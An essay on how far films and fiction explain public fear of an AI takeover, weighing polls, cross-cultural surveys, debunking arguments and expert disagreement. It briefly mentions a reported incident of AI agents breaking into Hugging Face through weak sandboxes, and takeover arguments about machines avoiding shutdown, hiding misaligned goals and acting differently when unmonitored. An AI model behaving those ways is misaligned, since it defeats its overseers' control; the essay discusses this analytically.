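| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

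The August 2023 figures in iHeart's *Poll* (2023) are as high as any from September 2026. Questions about what could happen someday get high figures in any year. The incidents and warnings of 2026 may well have frightened people, but showing that would require repeating an older question.

### Can films explain a quick rise?

The stock of films about hostile machines changes slowly. Nearly everyone who knew about Skynet in August 2023 had known about it the previous December, and according to Stat Significant, the share of AI characters who are villains has hardly changed in seventy years. Such slow change can't by itself explain a 14-point rise in concern in eight months. New films came out in that period, including *M3GAN* in January 2023, but most Americans had no opinion of *M3GAN* that April, so it can't plausibly have changed the mind of one adult in seven.

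YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups grew up with the same famous films, so the films can't explain why only liberals became more afraid. Politics may be a better explanation. President Trump opposes slowing AI down and has dismissed talk of machines getting out of control, and conservatives may have followed his lead while liberals came to distrust the industry.

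Old stories might still have been necessary for the rise in concern. Perhaps people believed the warnings of 2023 only because they had spent decades watching films in which machines turn on their makers, and would otherwise have dismissed them. In that case, concern rose when it did because of the warnings, but how much it rose depended partly on the films.

A simple formula shows why polls in one country can't settle this. Let *F* be how familiar people are with stories about hostile machines, and *W* how many warnings they have heard. Suppose that average concern is

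*a* + *bF* + *cW* + *dFW*.

Here *b* is the effect of stories alone, *c* is the effect of warnings alone, and *d* is the extra effect of a warning on people who know the stories. If *F* stays the same and *W* goes up by one unit, concern rises by *c* + *dF*, and a poll measures only this total.

Suppose that *F* is 10 and that concern rises by 14 points. Warnings might account for the whole rise on their own, with *c* at 14 and *d* at 0. Or *c* might be 4 and *d* might be 1, so that 10 of the 14 points depend on people knowing the stories. Both versions fit the poll equally well, but their predictions differ for a country where people know few such stories. If *F* is 2 there, the same increase in warnings would raise concern by 14 points in the first case and only 6 in the second.

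To find out, pollsters could ask the same question about AI takeover in several countries before and after the same burst of warnings, and measure how well people in each country know the stories. They could also record what a panel of people have seen and read, then wait for the next major warning. If the stories make warnings believable, people who know them should react more strongly. Both studies would still compare groups that differ in other ways, so the experiment with four combinations of story and argument would better test whether the two reinforce each other.

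People may also encounter old stories more often even when no new film comes out. When a journalist illustrates an article about ChatGPT with a picture of the Terminator, thousands of readers are reminded of a film from 1984, and such pictures can multiply within weeks. Researchers could check this by counting monthly news references to Skynet. However, the students in Budapest relied less on films after ChatGPT appeared, which doesn't suggest that the news had made them think about films more.

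### How far the arguments travel

If warnings influenced the public, philosophical arguments may have done so indirectly, through the people who gave the warnings. The best evidence that warnings had an effect comes from 2014. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied how Twitter users connected AI with risk from 2007 to 2018. They found that users mostly mentioned existential risk, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts who took public positions, since no AI disaster had happened that could explain it.

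In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. In October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The book may not have been what first worried Musk, but an argument of several hundred pages could clearly reach millions of people as a single frightening sentence. Most of them would have learned that a famous man was worried about AI, but very little about orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

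Neri and Cozman's evidence is limited because Twitter users were not typical of the public, and a person who posts about killer AI may be making fun of the idea. Films about AI also came out around that time, including *Transcendence* in April 2014 and *Ex Machina* in January 2015. Neri's later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, considers comics, television and films alongside intellectuals and the media.

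Press coverage of AI has included optimism as well as warnings. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) summarise several studies of this coverage in *Perception gaps in risk, benefit, and value between experts and public*. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined three decades of *New York Times* articles and found much more interest in AI after 2009, with more optimism than pessimism. Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo found that AI appeared in more newspaper headlines after the launch of ChatGPT than before, and that the later headlines were more negative, often presenting AI as an autonomous force beyond human control. A study of the magazine *WIRED* found that both positive and negative sentiment grew stronger.

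The change in headlines fits the jump in Pew's figures, but newspapers also respond to their readers' existing worries, so the headlines could partly reflect concern that was already there. It is at least possible that headlines also increase concern, since catastrophic headlines slightly raised people's ratings of existential risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. However, headlines about machines beyond human control rarely explain why a machine would resist control.

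No pollster seems to have asked people whether they know who Bostrom or Yudkowsky is, or whether they have read either man's book. Book sales couldn't show how many people know the arguments. Even a million sales in the United States, a huge success for a work of philosophy, would be fewer than one copy for every 200 adults, so most people who have met the arguments must have got them from articles, videos, podcasts or friends.

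In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries where they had learned about AI. The most common answers were social media (45%), television reports (42%), films or television shows (40%), magazine or online articles (32%) and family and friends (31%). Only 13% mentioned using products that contain AI. When answering in their own words, some people drew on fiction and others on real events. An American asked whether anyone watched films any more, since AI in them "ALWAYS ends badly". A Brazilian mentioned the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, whose software had pushed their noses down.

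Some poll answers suggest that people have heard the conclusion of the philosophical argument without its premises. Android Central (2025) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If more than half gave the first answer and 61% the second, more than one in ten must have given both. Those people can't be relying on the usual argument, which starts from a machine much more intelligent than people. They may be thinking of misuse, weapons that malfunction, or Wiener's fast and badly instructed machines. Or they may not have considered the two questions together.

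Jain's poll gives another reason to doubt that most worried people have worked through an argument. A quarter of voters thought extinction by AI likely but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Someone convinced that AI will probably kill everyone would normally treat it as an important issue. A few may see no point in voting on something they can't prevent, but many were probably expressing unease about AI rather than a considered forecast.

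Concern may depend on how much people know about AI. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This group may have encountered the arguments for AI risk and found them convincing. It is just as possible that worried people read more about AI, or that people who exaggerate their knowledge also choose strong answers. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* shows that the public is far more concerned about AI in general than experts are. Brauner and colleagues also found that academic experts expected lower risks and more benefits than the public across 71 possible developments.

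Members of the public therefore can't simply be copying the average expert. They hear from the most alarmed experts, and many take those warnings seriously. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI company heads believed their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

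A pollster could separate people who have encountered the philosophical argument from those who have only heard a warning by asking whether a machine would need to be conscious, or to hate people, before it could threaten humanity. The argument requires neither. YouGov already asks about consciousness, and in April 2026, 40% of Americans thought that AI systems were conscious or would at least probably become so. Nobody seems to have compared that 40%'s answers about extinction with everyone else's.

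### Countries with different robot stories

Robots are friendlier in some countries' fiction than in others'. Japan has Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people. India's best-known robot film, *Enthiran* (2010), is about an android that turns violent and builds an army of copies of itself. If a country's fiction determined how much its people feared AI, Indians should be more afraid of it than the Japanese.

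Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) found something closer to the opposite in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*. YouGov surveyed about 500 people for them in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The survey described four kinds of story about AI in war, including "uprising", in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators, and "dominance", in which smarter weapons attack enemies and protect their owners. Respondents reported which stories they knew, which had influenced them most and whether popular culture had affected their views on regulation.

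Most people in every country knew the uprising story, and some in each linked it with films such as *The Terminator*. But the dominance story had the most influence on people in every country. The uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. In Japan, 34% said that none of the four stories had affected their thinking, compared with only 9% in India.

Indians were also the most likely to say popular culture had shaped their views on regulation, at 57%, compared with 51% of Americans and 39% of the French. More than a quarter of Indians named specific works, mostly films, when asked what the four stories had left out. Yet they were the most positive about military AI, and many said it was good for the army or would reduce loss of life. Japanese respondents had grown up with much friendlier fictional robots, but their comments were overwhelmingly critical.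 One said it was scary to imagine AI running amok as in a film, while another dismissed popular culture as a fantasy world.

The survey was about weapons, which may explain much of the difference. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself, with or without AI, and one mentioned the country's pacifist constitution. Someone can love Astro Boy and still oppose military robots. The way people answer surveys also varies. Half the Japanese respondents were unsure whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, and Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers. In India, 15% of the answers to one open question were unusable, including some that an AI system had apparently written. Bode and colleagues did not design the study to establish causes or to represent whole populations.

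They found that many people worried about human malice and malfunctions as well as a machine uprising, and they suggest that the image of the Terminator "might be less influential than widely assumed". This is a reasonable reading of the comments, but people who are asked about weapons will naturally think of those who would use them, so the result may not apply to fears about AI in general.

Kelley and colleagues surveyed people about AI as a whole. They asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind and sorted the answers into groups.

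| Country | Worried | Excited | AI will be mostly good for society | Average age | Men in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% | 44 | 47% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% | 43 | 49% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% | 43 | 50% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% | 44 | 49% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% | 34 | 49% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% | 40 | 52% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% | 31 | 63% |
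| India | 9% | 36% | 51% | 30 | 70% |

The table covers all kinds of worry about AI, from privacy to job loss, so it doesn't rank countries by fear of an AI takeover. It again shows that hostile robots in Indian films haven't made Indians especially anxious.

The last two columns give reasons for caution. The Indian and Nigerian samples were much younger and more male than the others, and women in the American surveys were more afraid of AI than men. Kelley and colleagues weighted their results for age and sex, but online panels in poorer countries also tend to consist mostly of city dwellers. Members of Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please. People in countries with fast-growing economies may also have seen technology improve their lives more recently.

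South Korea's lower concern is harder to explain by income, since the country is rich but was only half as worried as the United States. South Koreans were the most likely to give answers about robots, science fiction or the future (38%, compared with 19% of Americans). They were also the most likely to call AI useful, and often mentioned voice assistants and automated homes. They may have been less worried because they thought of these familiar machines rather than frightening ones, though differences in news and politics between the two countries could also explain the gap.

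More recent surveys also find Americans unusually uneasy. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. People in most of those countries also know about the robots in Hollywood films, so just knowing about them can't explain why Americans are more concerned. Americans may watch more of these films than others do, but they also live in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based and where the heads of those companies give their warnings on the evening news.

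## Whether a fear learned from fiction is a mistaken one

Suppose Hollywood did turn out to be the reason Americans are more uneasy about AI than people elsewhere. AI could still be dangerous, but critics often treat a link with films as a reason to dismiss the fear. Their reasoning is easiest to assess as a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because what produced it does not track the truth. It has four premises:

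1. Fiction causes the public's fear of an AI takeover.
2. Writers and studios choose plots because they are dramatic, not because they are likely.
3. A belief with a cause like that is unjustified unless the believer has independent support for it.
4. The public has no independent support for its fear.

If all four are true, the public's fear of takeover is unjustified.

### Calling a danger science fiction

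Few critics state the whole argument, but several supply parts of it. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) claims that the "relentless dystopianism" of science fiction strongly shapes what the public and politicians think about AI, and that we are worse off for it. Opponents of licensing AI companies or pausing their work have urged lawmakers to take this distortion into account before they decide anything. Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction and blames people who read stories too literally. But she also thinks the influence ran the other way, since AI scientists sold Kubrick the story he told in *2001*.

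When prominent AI researchers call the danger science fiction, they usually mean that it is implausible, not that the fear came from fiction. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. He also places Geoffrey Hinton's case for alarm "in the land of science fiction". As he summarises it, Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works, can rebuild it in silicon and copy it without limit, and could pool what all the copies learn until the result was a superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Hinton might not accept the summary, but Jordan's objection is to the steps, and it would be just as strong if there were no fiction about AI.

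LeCun also gave technical reasons. According to 박, he argued in Seoul that outside mathematics and software, present systems only reproduce what people already know. He added that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

LeCun still dismisses fears that AI will cause human extinction. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called such fears wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because he thinks they are making some teenagers depressed. In October he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He does see some danger in present systems. Brown University (2026) reports him saying that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their own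 actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. This worry is about incompetent machines, so it is consistent with his dismissal of an AI takeover.

Researchers have long associated the danger with fiction. In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported scepticism of "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (recounted in Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021). But the panel had reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good had put forward as an argument.

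An argument that discredits the public's fear by tracing it to films works only if films caused the fear. Surveys and experiments have found little sign that they did, although such studies can't rule out an influence that has reached everybody. Films would also have to be the main cause, because if people would be only slightly less afraid without them, the argument can undermine only a small part of the fear.

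### Unjustified is not the same as false

The usual reply to a debunking argument is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists have since confirmed the ring by experiment, so the idea's origin is no longer a reason to doubt it.

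Debunking isn't always a fallacy, though. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers he was given the pill, and has no other information about the battle, should stop being sure who won. The pill would have given him the same belief if Napoleon had won, so his belief isn't evidence of who won.

Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, however, so the man's belief is true even though he has no right to be confident of it. He would make a second mistake if he decided that Napoleon must have won. He should look it up instead.

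The same distinction applies to the fear of an AI takeover. If someone's only reason to expect a takeover is *The Terminator*, her confidence is unjustified, and a critic can fairly say so. But a critic who concludes that there is therefore no danger commits the genetic fallacy, because where a fear came from doesn't determine whether machines could escape human control.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows what she should do instead. It can be written as

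new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real / probability of the evidence if it isn't).

Studios would presumably have made *The Terminator* whether or not machines could ever take over. If so, the film was equally likely to be made either way, and it should not change a viewer's odds of a takeover. Suppose everything else she knows supports a probability of 5%, but films have pushed her estimate up to 30%. Once she realises this, she should go back to 5%, not to zero. If everything else she knew supported 40%, she should go up to 40%, even though films had frightened her first.

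She may also be right to stay afraid at 5%. A passenger who learned that her plane had a 5% chance of crashing would have good reason to be frightened, even if she didn't expect it to crash. Critics who show that people overestimate the danger still need to show that the remaining probability is too small to worry about.

### How stories mislead

Writers who fear an AI takeover also warn against learning about AI from films. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky introduced that phrase in a 2003 talk. It means drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

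Yudkowsky thinks people who fear AI because of the Terminator films treat them more like the history of another planet, as a case of what happened when somebody built a clever machine. They don't believe the films are true. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when Skynet starts its war. Yudkowsky once treated fiction this way himself. When somebody cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence about the effects of connecting brains to computers, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was discussing a fictional character's injuries as if they were real.

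Yudkowsky also argues that even a careful science fiction writer isn't making a forecast, because a story has to follow one course of events. A forecaster can admit ignorance or spread probability over many outcomes. Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries to do the same, writing a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black disc with 45%.

A story contains many details, and each one makes it less likely to come true as told. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a claim of 100 bits, so it starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and seven more would bring them to 32 to 1, or 97%. It takes nearly all of this evidence just to make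 the scenario worth considering, and a person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is considering it without that evidence.

The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, but the reasoning is a strong objection to expecting any particular plot. It is a much weaker objection to the general claim that AI systems will escape human control. That claim leaves out the pods, the dark sky and the simulated world of *The Matrix*, and would be true in a vast number of futures. Someone who took the general idea from the film and dropped the details would need far less evidence to support it.

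A story can also contain a reason for fear that doesn't depend on the story's events. A viewer of *Colossus* may notice that a machine nobody can tamper with can't be corrected either. She can check that this is also true of real machines by thinking about them. The screenwriters' taste for drama may explain why the idea occurred to her, but it gives her no reason to doubt the idea.

Good-story bias is the tendency to overestimate the chances of futures that would make good stories. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people who correct for it should expect fewer heroic wars with robots but give more weight to disasters too dull or too sudden to film. Their estimate of the total risk could therefore rise, which is awkward for critics who blame fears of AI on fiction. Suppose films have led someone to put the chance of a robot war at 6% and the chance of a takeover that nobody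 has time to resist at 1%. After correcting for the bias, she might put them at 2% and 8%, raising the total from 7% to 10%.

But harmless futures can be dull too. A century in which AI systems do the accounts, improve slowly and never threaten anybody would make a poor film, so correcting for the bias should also make such a century seem more likely. Bostrom says only that the total risk may rise after the correction. Good-story bias is a reason to doubt robot wars, but it can't show whether to expect a quiet disaster or LeCun's gradual progress instead.

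### Dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film

The existence of *The Terminator* is no more evidence against a machine takeover than for one. Events imagined in fiction sometimes happen later. Jules Verne sent three men around the Moon in an 1870 novel, and astronauts flew around it in 1968.

People who write about AI risk think this mistake has damaged the debate. According to Eden, some critics have attributed film plots to authors who had rejected them. MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". Yudkowsky suggests that forcing people to begin by refuting *The Terminator* would be one of the most effective ways to skew the discussion.

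The reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face shows how a film can set the wrong standard for judging an AI incident. LeCun blamed the sandboxes and said OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* sums up his view by saying that Skynet did not wake up, and calls the diagnosis both reassuring and humiliating. Jordan also blames bad engineering and mocks people who think the agents are self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans.

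They may be right about the engineering. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to become conscious, and a machine that gets into other people's computers by following its instructions is much like the literal-minded machines Wiener warned about. People who expect the danger to look like Skynet are likely to find real incidents reassuring because they look different. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. Perfil notes that he concluded companies should answer for such failures, while LeCun concluded that there was nothing to be afraid of.

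Resemblance to a film is a poor test of whether a danger is real, because some dangers that many takeover sceptics accept also resemble films. In an earlier interview with Time, Yann LeCun compared scenarios of deliberate misuse to the plans of "James Bond" villains. Yet criminals do use AI, and the Los Angeles Times column that rejects the idea of takeover names misuse as the real threat. LeCun gave a better reply in the same interview when he pointed out that the printing press also helped people with bad intentions, and that its benefits were far greater.

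Another popular comparison likens worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. On this view, a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The reply works against people whose only objection is that the danger is distant. LeCun thinks the companies are spending their money on the wrong technology, so he could answer that their spending won't lead to the kind of AI people fear.

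A fear's close match with a film is sometimes a good reason to doubt it. Someone who predicts metal skeletons marching over human skulls probably got the image from James Cameron's Terminator films, and nothing about machines makes the skeletons likely. But the match is a reason to doubt the copied details, not the possibility of losing control of AI.

Fiction can also make people too calm about AI. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* describes its writer's childhood love of R2-D2 and asks whether stories about friendly machines have blinded people to what AI really is. Writers choose friendly machines for their charm rather than their accuracy. Anyone who uses the debunking argument against people frightened by Skynet should also use it against people reassured by R2-D2.

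### Testing the philosophers

Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge all knew some fiction about the danger they described, and a critic could use this to debunk them too. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) discusses science fiction together with the study of existential risk. He argues that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, helped by vague concepts and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Drezner, who is less hostile, says experts and citizens both turn to fiction because there are few historical examples of a technology threatening to end the world.

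In 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which countries fight with atomic bombs. He later said he had wanted to keep his patent on the reaction secret because he knew from Wells what it would mean. His fear owed a good deal to the novel, but it was based on physics that his colleagues could check without reading Wells. Novels are still not a reliable guide to real dangers, since Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars.

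Readers can assess philosophical arguments about AI in the same way, because a premise that someone has stated and defended doesn't become weaker if a story suggested it. For example, whether a machine with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off depends on its goal and its options. A reader can check that reasoning without knowing whether *2001* influenced Omohundro.

Debunking threatens a judgement more when nobody has defended it in full. Two people can disagree tenfold about the danger because one gives each premise of the takeover argument a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each one 0.5. People often choose these probabilities by what feels plausible, and years of reading science fiction could affect that. In the same paper that describes good-story bias, Bostrom gives his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from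 any cause, below 25%. He supports this with many risks and some general considerations, but he doesn't derive the number from them, so a critic may reasonably ask what else shaped it.

A philosopher who loved stories about superintelligence as a teenager is more likely to spend a career studying these arguments than one who found the stories silly, and this selection could make the field more alarmed than the evidence warrants. The best remedy is to replace feelings with observations where possible. For example, researchers can measure whether badly designed goals lead present systems to behave differently when there are no signs of monitoring, regardless of what fiction the researchers grew up reading.

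### Trusting experts who disagree

Nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes cancer has taken it on trust, and is justified in believing it. Similarly, people who have never read Bostrom may have support for their fear that is independent of fiction if a competent expert has warned them. They don't need to know the argument behind the warning, but the expert must have based it on more than fiction.

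The experts disagree. Hinton has said he is sounding the alarm about the "existential threat" of powerful AI systems taking control, as quoted in Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has no such worry. Because both men won the same award, a layperson can't use it to decide which of them is right.

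Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He points out that an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. This is a fair point, but specialists in a danger are also more likely to believe in it. Most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, at least partly because believers are more likely to take up the subject. The people who know the arguments about AI risk best may therefore be an unrepresentative group.

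Hidden motives don't settle the matter either, since each side can find some in the other. Yampolskiy compares AI companies that play down the risk with tobacco companies that denied the harm of cigarettes. Jordan thinks company heads play up the risk, partly so they can later tell shareholders that they missed their targets because they were saving humanity. According to Alliancy, LeCun said in Paris that some of the alarm is a show of ethics, and he saw "an enormous superiority complex" behind it. LeCun has an interest too, since he runs a company that is developing a rival to language models. Like the debunking argument about films, these arguments about experts can lower our trust in a speaker without showing that the speaker is wrong.

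In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. Most of those invited didn't reply, and few AI researchers have studied the question closely. Still, the result suggests that more than a tiny fringe of experts are worried, though a typical researcher isn't convinced that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

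Suppose a layperson listens to one expert who puts the danger at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%, and trusts them equally. The average is about 5%. To get below 1%, she would have to give the sceptic more than 90% of her trust:

0.91 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 10% ≈ 1%.

Averaging the estimates seems to give alarmed experts an unfair advantage, because anyone can pull the average up by naming a high number. One solution is to multiply the two estimates and take the square root, which gives 1% instead of 5%. Another is to count only people who can explain how they got their numbers, which might exclude some experts on both sides. Whichever method she chooses, disagreement among experts she has reason to trust justifies neither near-certainty that AI will kill everyone nor "zero concerns".

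A layperson can also look at which experts make claims that future events could provide evidence against. LeCun says language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and those who expect a takeover say systems with the wrong goals will get better at hiding those goals. Both claims are about what machines will do in the next few years, and people can follow the results in the news without judging whether Hinton or LeCun has better motives.
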